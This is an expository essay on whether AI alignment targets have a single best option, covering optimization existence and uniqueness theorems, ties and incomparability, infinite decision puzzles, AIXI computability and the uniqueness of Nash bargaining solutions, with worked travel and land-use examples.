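# Does an alignment target need a unique optimum, and what happens when it lacks one?

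## What it means for a target to have one best option, several or none

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment target is whatever the designers want a system to optimize or satisfy. Researchers have proposed many kinds, including a bargain between people whose interests conflict, a ranking that combines everyone's preferences, a score that a machine learns from human judgments, and the wishes people would have after long and well-informed reflection. Training can fail to make a system follow its target. Even with perfect training, though, the target may not determine what the system should do. A target may have one best option, several or none. If it has several, something else determines how the system behaves.

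People also use the word "target" for things that differ widely in precision. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, describes three steps toward a usable one: a high-level idea such as helpfulness, a detailed specification that other people can read and criticize, and an encoding that a training process can work with. The AI company Anthropic skipped the written specification when it first trained a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Crowd workers rated a model's responses, and the company used the ratings to train other models that scored responses during the assistant's training. An encoding like that gives each response a number, so the best response is whichever scores highest, whereas the word "helpful" alone often leaves open whether a short answer is better than a long one.

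### Four plans and a score

The feasible set contains the options, policies or outcomes a system can choose from. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. An optimum is a feasible option that no other feasible option beats by the target's standard. Two options tie if they rank exactly equal by that standard. A reward function assigns a numerical score to outcomes or responses, and training pushes the system to raise that score.

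Suppose a family asks an assistant to book a journey from London to Edinburgh. The assistant has four plans, and the target scores each from 0 to 10 for price, speed and comfort.

| Plan | One optimum | Two optima | No optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early train | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Late train | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Coach | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight | 4 | 4 | 10 − 1/n after n rounds of fare-hunting |

With the scores in the "one optimum" column, the assistant books the late train. With two optima, the highest score is still 9, but the late train and the coach both reach it, so the target doesn't determine which one to book. The choice then depends on a selection rule, which is whatever picks one option when the target leaves several, whether or not anyone designed it, such as a coin flip, alphabetical order or a habit left over from earlier training.

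In the "no optimum" column, the assistant can search for better fares without limit, and each round improves the flight a little. One round scores 9, two score 9.5 and ten score 9.9. The scores approach 10 but never reach it, and whatever number of rounds the assistant stops at, one more would have scored higher.

That problem arises because there are endless versions. If the list of plans is finite and each plan has a number, at least one plan must have the highest number. Without numbers, even four plans can lack an optimum. Comparing plans in pairs, the family might prefer the coach to the flight, the flight to the late train, the late train to the coach, and all three to the early train, so that every plan loses to another.

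### When an optimum exists

Farina (2025) explains in *Nonlinear Optimization*, a set of MIT course notes, that a scored problem can lack a solution in two ways. Either the feasible set is empty, or for every feasible option there is a better one. Farina's examples concern minimizing, but the same reasoning applies to maximizing. One example is the function −10 + e^(−x) over all real numbers, which gets closer to −10 as x increases but never reaches it. The flight in the table is the same case with the signs reversed.

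The standard guarantee against this is the Weierstrass theorem, under which an optimum exists if the score is continuous and the feasible set is compact and not empty. Continuous means that a small enough change in the option makes only a small change in the score, so the score can't rise towards some point and then drop suddenly at the point itself. In a space with finitely many dimensions, compact means that the set is bounded, so it doesn't extend to infinity, and closed, so it includes its own edges. A limit of twenty rounds of fare-hunting would give the assistant an optimum, at 9.95. The edges matter if, for example, the budget is "anything under £200" and more money always buys a more comfortable seat. There is then no best budget, because for any sum below £200 a slightly larger one is still allowed. If the rule were "£200 or less", the best budget would be £200.

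These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an optimum to exist. Farina shows that a nonempty closed set always contains a point nearest to any given place, even if the set is unbounded. Points farther away than some chosen member of the set cannot be the nearest, so one can ignore them and apply the theorem to what remains. Even when an optimum exists, Farina notes, finding it is generally computationally intractable if the problem has no convenient structure.

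### When there is only one

A unique optimum requires stronger conditions, and the usual sufficient one is a strictly concave score on a convex feasible set. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. A score is strictly concave if a blend of two different options always scores higher than the same weighted average of their scores, so its graph curves downward everywhere, like a dome.

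A strictly concave score on a convex set of feasible options can't have two best options. If two different options tied for the highest score, the option halfway between them would also be feasible, because the set is convex, and would score higher than both, because the score is strictly concave. Beker's *Lecture Notes*, for an economics course at Warwick, prove the same result from a weaker condition, strict quasi-concavity, which requires only that an option between two others score higher than the worse of them.

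A target whose score has a flat top can have many optima. Suppose the assistant spends x hours double-checking the booking, where x is between 0 and 6, and the score is the smallest of x, 2 and 6 − x. The score rises for the first two hours, stays at 2 from two to four hours, and then falls as checking takes time from the family's day. The score is continuous and the range of hours is closed and bounded, so an optimum exists. The range is also convex and the score is concave, but not strictly, because part of it is level. Every amount of checking from two to four hours is optimal. Beker's notes cover this case: when a concave score is not strictly concave, every point between two optima is also an optimum.

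Plateaus don't prevent an optimum from existing, and they are easy to create. Any score with a ceiling, a pass mark or whole-number grades can have one. The convexity condition often fails too, since no journey is halfway between a train and a coach. Letting the assistant randomize makes the options convex but doesn't break a tie. If the late train and the coach each score 9, then any random choice between them also has an expected score of 9, whether the odds are 50–50 or 70–30, so two tied plans become infinitely many tied policies.

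Adding a little curvature to the flat-topped score gives it a unique optimum, but the location of that optimum is arbitrary. Suppose a designer subtracts a tiny penalty, ε(x − c)², where ε is a very small positive number and c is any point between 2 and 4. The only optimum is now exactly c. Since c has nothing to do with how good the checking was, the designer has picked the answer while barely changing the score. When a designer offers a uniqueness proof as reassurance, the single optimum may therefore come from a term that nobody meant as a statement of values.

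### What exactly should be unique?

So far "unique" has described the best option. In discussions of alignment it can also describe the utility function, the policy, the outcome or the value achieved, and one of these can be unique when another is not.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's preferences between gambles match the probability-weighted averages of the numbers. Such a function is never fully unique. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains why with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If being dry but burdened with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry and unburdened 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. Changing the numbers to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but taking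 the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The order of the outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the choice. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the choice unchanged. For example, doubling the original numbers and adding 3 gives 13 for taking the umbrella and 11 for leaving it.

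This freedom to choose the scale and zero point doesn't matter for one person, but it can matter when a target adds up the utilities of several people. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by a hundred doesn't change her preferences, but it can make them outweigh Bob's in the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if utilities only measure each person's own preferences, nothing makes Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10.

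Several options can share the highest score, but there is only one highest score, if one exists. The same holds for choices that unfold over time, which are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, where an agent moves between states and collects rewards or incurs penalties along the way. If the states and actions are finite in number, an optimal policy always exists under the usual criteria. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share one value function, which gives the best achievable total from each state. Both *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) state this result. For example, a robot that has to get three squares east and three squares north can take many different routes that all have the same minimum length.

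There can also be a single best policy that doesn't settle on a single action. In one problem in Farina's notes, the objective is the expected score plus a bonus for spreading probability across plans. The solution gives equally good plans equal probability, so there is exactly one best policy, but a random draw still decides which plan the family gets. Different policies can also lead to the same outcome, as when two ways of searching end in the same booking.

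These distinctions matter when judging alignment from behavior. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) had language models play seven simple economic games, each in many wordings with the same payoffs. One version called a player "Participant 365" and another "Employee 47". Patterns fitted to the models' choices under some wordings often predicted their choices less well under others. The researchers take such a gap as evidence of misalignment. That inference is sound if, as they explicitly assume, the human evaluator has exactly one best probability distribution over actions in each game. If two distributions were both best, a model could choose differently under two wordings without choosing worse under either. If train and coach tied, for example, an assistant could book the train for "Mr. Lee" and the coach for "Customer 12" and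 lose nothing by the target's standard. Any objection to that would have to rest on something other than the target's score.

### Where several answers come from

The family's late train and coach both score 9. The simplest explanation is that the two plans are equally good for them. If so, there is nothing more to find out, and they lose nothing by flipping a coin.

Or the family may have a clear preference that the assistant cannot see, because it only has a record of trips from years when no coach ran. This is a shortage of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The purchases fit a utility function that values apples above oranges, but they also fit an absurd one that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The paper also cites Armstrong and Mindermann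 (2018), who showed that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Sometimes a well-chosen question would reveal the preference. In other cases, even unlimited data of the available kind would fit several reward functions, a condition known as partial identifiability.

A target can also be indeterminate, as when the family asks for "the most comfortable journey" and nothing about them or their words determines whether legroom counts for more than quiet. Philosophers compare this to the word "bald". For some heads, there is no fact about whether the word applies, even if we count every hair. Likewise, measuring the seats more carefully won't help the assistant, because somebody has to decide what "comfortable" means.

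Finally, the family may come to like whatever it gets used to. After a few trips by train they would prefer the train, and after a few by coach the coach. Either preference is stable once formed, and where they started determines which one they form. Any target defined as the resting point of a process can have several possible resting points in the same way. Some alignment proposals define the target like this. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes one in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. The aligned policy is an equilibrium, meaning that no rival does better against it than it does against itself. The survey reports that this equilibrium is unique if one considers only policies that give some probability to the same responses as the reference model, which is the model before reward training. So a resting point, like the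 highest point of a curve, is guaranteed to be unique only under certain conditions.

A log of the assistant's scores would look the same in all of these cases. It would show 9 and 9.

### Ties and incomparable options

Even when the evidence is complete, two options are not necessarily equal just because neither is better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but if they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, describes a similar choice between investment banking and graphic art. If the bank raises its offer by 500 dollars a month, the banking job improves but need not become better than the job in graphic art.

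The small-improvement test can show that two options are not tied. It starts with two options, A and B, neither better than the other, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+. If A and B are tied, A+ must be better than B, because anything better than A is also better than whatever equals A. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B were not tied. Two options are usually called incomparable when neither is better and they are not equal.

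The test rules out an exact tie, provided one accepts the judgments that go into it. Whether it proves more is disputed. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, lists rival explanations of the apparent cases. One career may be better, or the two exactly equal, without the chooser being able to tell, in which case 500 dollars would leave the chooser just as unsure. Or "better" may be too vague a word to have a definite answer here. The first explanation treats apparent incomparability as a shortage of evidence, and the second treats it as an indeterminate target. Chang herself holds that such options stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that John Broome's best-known argument for the vagueness reading depends on a principle that has drawn many counterexamples, though others defend the reading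 because it needs no new relation between values. Most participants in the dispute agree that one should not treat the two careers as exactly equal, and for an AI system that agreement matters more than the dispute.

Incomparability also makes it unclear whether a target has several best options or none. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards of justified choice. The stricter one requires a best option to be at least as good as every alternative, while the weaker one requires only that no alternative be better. If careers in law and music are incomparable, neither meets the stricter standard, but both meet the weaker one. The definition of an optimum as an option that nothing beats follows the weaker standard, so it counts the two careers as two optima. With an ordinary numerical score, both standards pick out the same options, because for any two numbers, either they are equal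 or one is larger.

For the same reason, no ordinary reward function can represent incomparability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such pairs "preferential gaps" and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 that found them in people. A designer who has to put numbers on the two careers must either rank one above the other or declare a tie, and a small improvement to either one breaks the tie. Suppose the family finds the train and the coach incomparable, and the assistant scores each 9. If the coach fare then drops by five pounds, the coach scores 9.01 and the assistant books it every time, even though the family still finds the two incomparable.

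## When there is no best option at all

No flight is best in the fare-hunting example, but the family gets a cheap ticket wherever the assistant stops. When options keep improving forever, the outcome can be much worse if the agent decides afresh each day whether to stop. Suppose a prize is worth 1 − 1/n to an agent that claims it after waiting n days, and nothing to an agent that never claims it. The prize is worth 0.5 after 2 days, 0.9 after 10 days and 0.99 after 100 days. The supremum of these values (the smallest number that none of them exceeds) is 1. No waiting time gives exactly 1, and any plan to claim the prize can be improved by waiting one more day.

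Waiting n + 1 days instead of n adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the payoff. After 100 days the gain is only about 0.0001, but it never falls to zero. An agent that only compares claiming today with claiming tomorrow will therefore wait every day and get nothing.

Adding "never claim" to the options doesn't create an optimum. It closes the set, as the Weierstrass theorem requires, but the payoff is no longer continuous, because it rises towards 1 and then drops to 0 at "never claim". *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which an infinite sequence of apparently justified choices converges on a choice worth far less than those leading up to it.

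### Pollock's wine and Satan's apple

The philosopher John Pollock posed the problem in 1983 with a bottle of wine. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but in the passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes, "EverBetter Wine" improves forever. The owner has no best time to drink it, because any year is too early and never drinking it wastes the bottle.

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, lists Pollock among the philosophers who think someone in this position can rationally settle on an arbitrarily high level. Roy Sorensen, whom Tucker also cites, holds that every choice is irrational because no option is optimal. This view doesn't help the owner much, since drinking after fifty years and drinking tonight are both irrational on it, even though waiting fifty years is clearly better.

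Pollock later argued that most real planning is like this. In *Against Optimality*, an office robot has to deliver a copy to one of two offices, and going to office 1 has the higher expected value. But going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better still, and going to office 1 and then recharging is better than that. Because a planner can nearly always add another useful errand, a rule that allows a plan only if no other plan is better would exclude every plan. The argument doesn't apply to plans that cover the agent's whole existence, because they can't be extended, but no real agent could construct one. Even an agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for about 10^90 situations.

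Pollock concludes that an agent should make any change that raises the expected value of its plans taken together, and when it has to act, should follow the best plans it has found so far. This works for the robot, because its deliveries have deadlines, but it works badly for the wine. Replacing "drink it next year" with "drink it the year after" always raises the expected value, so an owner who reconsiders every year never opens the bottle.

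*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a case that separates choosing a plan from carrying it out. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may eat any pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and can still stay. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave anyway, so she may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

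If Eve must choose the whole set of pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's inference. It would be sound in a finite case. Someone with finitely many outfits, whose green trousers improve every outfit, should wear the green trousers, because one outfit must be best and any outfit without them could be improved by adding them. Eve has no best set of pieces, so this argument doesn't apply to her. She does well to take a large finite number, but no particular number is the right one. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational, so that two pieces are better than one and three are better than two.

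Deciding piece by piece is harder. If Eve can irrevocably bind herself to taking only the first million pieces, she is back in the earlier situation. If she only intends to stop there, she will have good reason to take one more when she reaches a million. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice can't influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she reasons incorrectly.

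The binding has to be extremely reliable. If Eve resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one anyway, she will almost certainly take infinitely many.

The defence of Eve's reasoning depends on the claim that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this claim has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected. For someone designing an agent, this dispute about rationality matters less than what happens to Eve, which both sides agree on. A system that re-optimizes at every step can ruin itself without making a mistake by its own standard, and an ability to commit would prevent this.

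### What the repairs cost

An upper bound on utilities, which some theorists would require, doesn't help with the prize, because its payoffs already never exceed 1. Arntzenius and colleagues give a similar example, in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. If utility rises with lifespan towards an upper bound, there is still no best lifespan, but "pick a very large number" is useful advice because it gets the person close to the bound. That reason doesn't apply if utility rises in proportion to lifespan, because then there is no bound.

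Bounding utility also rules out some preferences that seem coherent. In one example, Methuselah prefers any chance of extending his life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, provided the extension is long enough. Some think only unbounded utilities can represent this preference.

Discounting gives the prize an optimum. If each day's delay cuts the value by 1 percent, claiming after n days is worth 0.99^n × (1 − 1/n), which is highest, at about 0.81, when n is 10 or 11. With a discount of 0.1 percent a day, the best time is 32 days. The best date depends on the discount rate, so a designer who discounts only to make the problem solvable also chooses the date without meaning to. But discounting doesn't produce an optimum if the payoff grows fast enough. A prize that grows by 2 percent a day has no best claiming day at a daily discount of 1 percent.

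A finite horizon is a simpler fix. If the offer lapses after ten days, the agent should claim on the tenth and get 0.9. If it lapses after a thousand, the agent should claim on the thousandth and get 0.999. This has no downside when the deadline is real, but if the designer invents one, the agent ignores everything after it. It would take a trivial gain on the last day even if that caused a catastrophe the next morning.

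The designer could instead accept any option that falls short of the supremum by less than some small amount, ε. With ε = 0.01, every waiting time from 101 days upwards is acceptable. That leaves infinitely many acceptable options, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule could be to take the earliest, but it can't be to take the best, because there is still no best waiting time.

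The tolerance also has to apply to the agent's behavior over time. The plan to claim tomorrow is still acceptable on day 101 and again on day 102, so an agent that picks a new acceptable plan each morning could wait forever. The tolerance ε also doesn't help if the payoffs have no upper bound, because every option is then worse than some other option by more than 0.01. Accepting near-best options resembles satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough, though a designer might choose to satisfice even where a best option exists.

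### Ties that a computer cannot recognize

A tolerance can be useful even when an optimum exists. Leike and Hutter (2015) found this in *On the Computability of AIXI*, which studies a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, considers a vast class of possible environments, gives more weight to those that simpler programs generate, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. If rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and possible observations, an optimal policy always exists, though there may be several. Leike and Hutter note that how the agent breaks a tie "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary" for its reward, but it is hard to find out whether there is a tie.

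No program can compute AIXI exactly, so Leike and Hutter ask whether a program could approach it in the limit. A policy is limit computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right action, even though an observer can't tell when it has settled. Suppose a program estimates the values of two actions more and more closely. If the values differ, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on the better action. If the values are exactly equal, the higher estimate may keep switching from one action to the other, so the program may never settle. A rule such as "in a tie, go left" doesn't solve this, because the estimates never establish that the values are equal.

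Leike and Hutter construct particular environments in which exact optimization with a fixed tie-breaking rule is not limit computable. Their proof for AIXI itself covers only the original infinite-horizon definition, and only for certain choices of the universal computer on which AIXI's weights depend. Ties are not the only obstacle under that definition, which counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. The agent would choose a tiny reward in an environment that continues over a reward of 1 after which the environment ends.

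Leike and Hutter call a policy ε-optimal if, after every possible history, its value is within ε of the best achievable. Finding such a policy requires only approximate values and an arbitrary ordering of the actions to choose between those whose approximate values match. An ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable if it has a finite lifetime or if its total also counts rewards in futures that end. Under the original infinite-horizon definition, some ε-optimal versions are still not limit computable. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time, so the lost value shrinks too. But the arbitrary ordering now settles some choices between actions whose true values differ slightly, as well as exact ties.

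### Unbeaten but not best

In the wine example, a better option is always available. Incomparability causes a different problem, and Sen's two standards of choice help to separate the two. Sen calls an option maximal if no other option is better, and optimal if it meets the stricter standard of being at least as good as every other option. An option only has to be maximal to count as an optimum, even if it isn't optimal in Sen's sense.

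Suppose a family judges journeys by speed and comfort but has no view about how much comfort a given amount of speed is worth. Plan A scores 8 for speed and 3 for comfort, plan B scores 3 and 8, and plan C scores 2 and 2. One plan is better than another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. A and B are both better than C, and neither is better than the other, so both are maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other.

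A finite list of options always contains a maximal one, as long as "better than" never forms a cycle, as it sometimes does with majority preferences. One can start with any option and keep moving to a better one until no better one is left. EverBetter Wine has no maximal drinking date, because every date is followed by a better one. Whoever drinks the wine has therefore passed up a better option, which is not true of someone who picks plan A.

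Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, stresses that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. An agent that refused to act without an optimal option could not choose between A and B. Requiring only a maximal option lets it act, but it then needs a selection rule to choose between them.

### Adding up welfare in an infinite world

A target that tells a system to maximize total welfare can fail to rank outcomes that involve infinitely many people. If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if everyone's welfare rises to 2. The usual first remedy is the Pareto principle. Under this principle, one world is better than another if both contain the same people, some of them are better off in it, and nobody is worse off. This ranks the world of 2s above the world of 1s, but it doesn't apply when some people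 gain and others lose.

Suppose four worlds contain the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. In each world, every person has a welfare of 1 or 0, in a pattern that repeats forever.

| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
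| Dense | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The philosopher Amanda Askell argued in her 2018 thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, that a great many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable. The same kind of argument applies to Even and Odd, although they look equally good.

Suppose Even is at least as good as Odd. Sparse and Dense are related as Even and Odd are: infinitely many people have 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, infinitely many have the reverse, and there is nobody else. If it doesn't matter which particular people are which, Sparse must be at least as good as Dense. But Odd is better than Sparse by the Pareto principle, since persons 3, 7, 11 and so on are better off and nobody is worse off. Dense is better than Even for the same reason. So Even is at least as good as Odd, which is better than Sparse, which is at least as good as Dense, which is better than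 Even, and Even would have to be better than itself. Assuming that Odd is at least as good as Even leads to the same contradiction, so neither world is better, and they aren't equally good.

One reply, which draws on 1997 work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, is that people also have positions in space and time. Suppose they stand in a line in numerical order. Among the first thousand, total welfare is 500 in both Even and Odd, 250 in Sparse and 750 in Dense. Sparse is then worse than Dense, so the two pairs are no longer alike and the contradiction disappears.

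This reply makes the ranking depend on where people stand, so moving them around could reverse it without making anyone better or worse off. The ranking can also depend on where the count starts. If one counts from person 1, Odd is ahead by one after every odd number of people and level after every even number, but counting from person 2 gives Even that advantage. The reply is most convincing when the options leave everyone in the same place and there is a natural point to count from, such as the place where the agent acts.

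Uncertainty can cause similar trouble even if every possible future is finite. In the Pasadena game, the possible outcomes of a gamble contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to its expected value. These terms sum to about 0.69 in that order but can sum to any number in other orders, so the gamble has no definite expected value. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over humanity's future whose expected total is also undefined. If so, a target that ranks options by expected total welfare alone never ranks one real option above another. Wilkinson considers this result absurd and therefore a reason not to rely on expected value alone. In Sen's terms, every option would be maximal, including those that help nobody.

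## Bargaining solutions and the conditions under which they are unique

A bargain is one of the few alignment targets with a proof of uniqueness. In a bargaining problem, several parties can gain by cooperating but disagree about what to do. Nash (1950) showed in *The Bargaining Problem* that, under certain conditions, exactly one outcome for two parties meets a short list of requirements. Later work extends the result to larger groups, so a designer could in principle apply it to everyone an AI system affects.

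Suppose Alice and Bob own a plot of land and can use it only if they agree on how. A garden gives Alice a utility of 4 and Bob a utility of 1, while a workshop gives Alice 1 and Bob 4. If they don't agree, the land stays empty and both get 0. The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, here (0, 0). Nash's solution is the feasible outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

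The garden and the workshop both have a product of 4, so they tie. But Alice and Bob could also toss a fair coin to choose between them, which would give each an expected utility of 2.5 and a product of 6.25. Any other odds would give a lower product, so the fair coin is the only solution. Randomizing couldn't break the family's tie between the train and the coach, but it helps here because Nash's rule multiplies the parties' expected utilities, and the product of two numbers with a fixed total is highest when they are equal.

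### Why there is only one solution

Nash assumes that the feasible utilities form a compact, convex set and that some outcome leaves both parties better off than no deal. Allowing lotteries over outcomes makes the set convex. The product of the parties' gains over no deal is continuous, so by the Weierstrass theorem it reaches a maximum on this compact set.

Suppose two different outcomes, with gains (a, b) and (s, t), tie for the highest product, so that ab = st = P. The outcome halfway between them is also feasible, and its product is P − (a − s)(b − t)/4. Since P is positive, whichever outcome gives the first party more must give the second party less, so (a − s)(b − t) is negative. The halfway product is therefore higher than P, which contradicts the assumption that P was the highest. For the garden and the workshop, the halfway product is 4 + 9/4, or 6.25.

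This shows that the product has one maximum, but not why anyone should maximize it. Nash derives this rule from four requirements. No other available outcome may make both parties better off than the solution does. If the situation is the same for both parties, they must gain equally. Changing the units of either party's utility must not change the outcome chosen. And if some options are removed but the solution remains available, it must still be the solution, a condition now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

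Since units don't matter, one can rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) at the middle of its outer edge. If the whole square were feasible, the first two requirements would select (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is still available when the options are limited to the feasible outcomes, the last requirement makes it the solution there too.

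The solution is unique in utilities, but several outcomes can provide those utilities. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. If they can also pay each other, and one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each, the best trades produce a total gain of 18 units and each man gets 9. The whip, the bat and a hat are worth 2 to either man, so each can go to either of them with the payment adjusted to match, which gives eight trades with the same utilities.

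Nash treats such trades as equivalent. That is reasonable if utility captures everything that matters, but an AI system carrying out the bargain would still need a rule to decide who keeps the hat. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restates Nash's requirements in terms of goods and lotteries instead of utilities. To recover the uniqueness result, de Clippel has to add the further condition that preferences about unavailable options make no difference.

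### When the parties can't use lotteries

Without the coin, the garden and the workshop tie again, and the solution becomes unstable. If Bob could get 0.01 from the empty land, the garden's product would fall to 3.96 and the workshop's to 3.99, so Bob would get the workshop. If Alice had that advantage instead, she would get the garden. With lotteries, the same change in Bob's position would reduce Alice's expected utility by only 0.005.

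Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, give two reasons why lotteries may be unacceptable. The first is that people end up with a lottery's outcome, which can be unequal even when the lottery is fair. Suppose two free people toss a fair coin to decide which of them will be the other's slave, and both prefer this gamble to staying free. The arrangement is equal and benefits both before the toss, but hardly anyone would call it egalitarian afterwards. The second reason is that the loser would break the agreement unless a binding contract prevented it. A sufficiently powerful AI system could enforce the agreement, but the outcome would be just as unequal.

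Economists have responded in several ways, the simplest of which is to accept the tie. Kaneko proposed in 1980 that the solution should be the whole set of outcomes with the highest product, according to the survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020). *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) extended Kaneko's results to finite lists of options, such as a garden and a workshop. This approach requires a weaker idea of equal treatment than Nash's symmetry requirement, which would give Alice and Bob equal gains. Neither project does that. Kaneko's version requires only that if the garden is a solution, its mirror image, the workshop, is one too.

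A second response is to require a single outcome and give up symmetry. Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, studied rules that choose one outcome, leave every party better off than without a deal, and satisfy Nash's independence requirement. If such a rule's choice also doesn't depend on units when the options are convex, the rule must choose from the outcomes that maximize a weighted product of the parties' gains, in which some parties' gains may count for more than others'. Outcomes can still tie under this weighting. Xu and Yoshihara describe later work on a "dictatorial selection", which can break ties by always favoring the same party. If that party were Alice, she would get the garden whenever the two projects tied.

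Conley and Wilkie's solution keeps both symmetry and uniqueness, but it can waste a lot of utility. They first find the Nash solution that would apply if lotteries were allowed. Then they draw a straight line from the disagreement point to that solution and choose the last point on the line that the parties can reach, assuming that parties can always throw utility away. For Alice and Bob, the line runs towards (2.5, 2.5) but leaves the feasible set at (1, 1), so Alice gets no more than she would from the workshop, and Bob no more than he would from the garden. In an example from Xu and Yoshihara, the available outcomes are (1, 36), (36, 1) and (2, 18), and this method gives each party 2. Compared with (2, 18), the second party loses 16 and the first party gains nothing.

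Ok and Zhou's *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems* shows that if convexity isn't guaranteed, no rule can always choose a single outcome, change its choice only slightly when the options change slightly, and never pass over an outcome that would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

A designer could still add a fairness test to break some ties. Xu and Yoshihara consider three outcomes in which the two parties' gains multiply to 36: (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4). They compare each party's gain with the most that party could get, which is 9 for the first party and 12 for the second. The worse-off party gets a third of its maximum in (3, 12) and (9, 4) but half in (6, 6), so they choose (6, 6). The same test can't break the tie between the garden and the workshop, because either project leaves one party with exactly a quarter of its maximum.

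### What the proof takes as given

Even with lotteries, the uniqueness proof applies only once the problem is specified. The answer for Alice and Bob changes with the specification, although every problem below except the one in the second-to-last row has a single solution.

| Rule | Change to the example | Chance of a garden |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | None | 50% |
| Nash | Bob gets 0.5 without a deal | 42% |
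| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Bob gets 0.5 without a deal | 47% |
| Nash | Carol, who wants what Alice wants, joins | 78% |
| Nash | Alice's utilities double | 50% |
| Equal gains | Alice's utilities double | 22% |
| Highest total | None | Any |
| Highest total | Alice's utilities double | 100% |

If Bob can get 0.5 from the empty land, perhaps by parking a van there, the disagreement point moves to (0, 0.5) and Nash's solution moves to (2.25, 2.75). Bob gains 0.25 and Alice loses 0.25, even though neither project has become more or less useful.

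*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four requirements also has a unique solution. This rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the van example, Alice could gain at most 4 and Bob at most 3.5. Each gets 60 percent of that maximum, which brings them to (2.4, 2.6).

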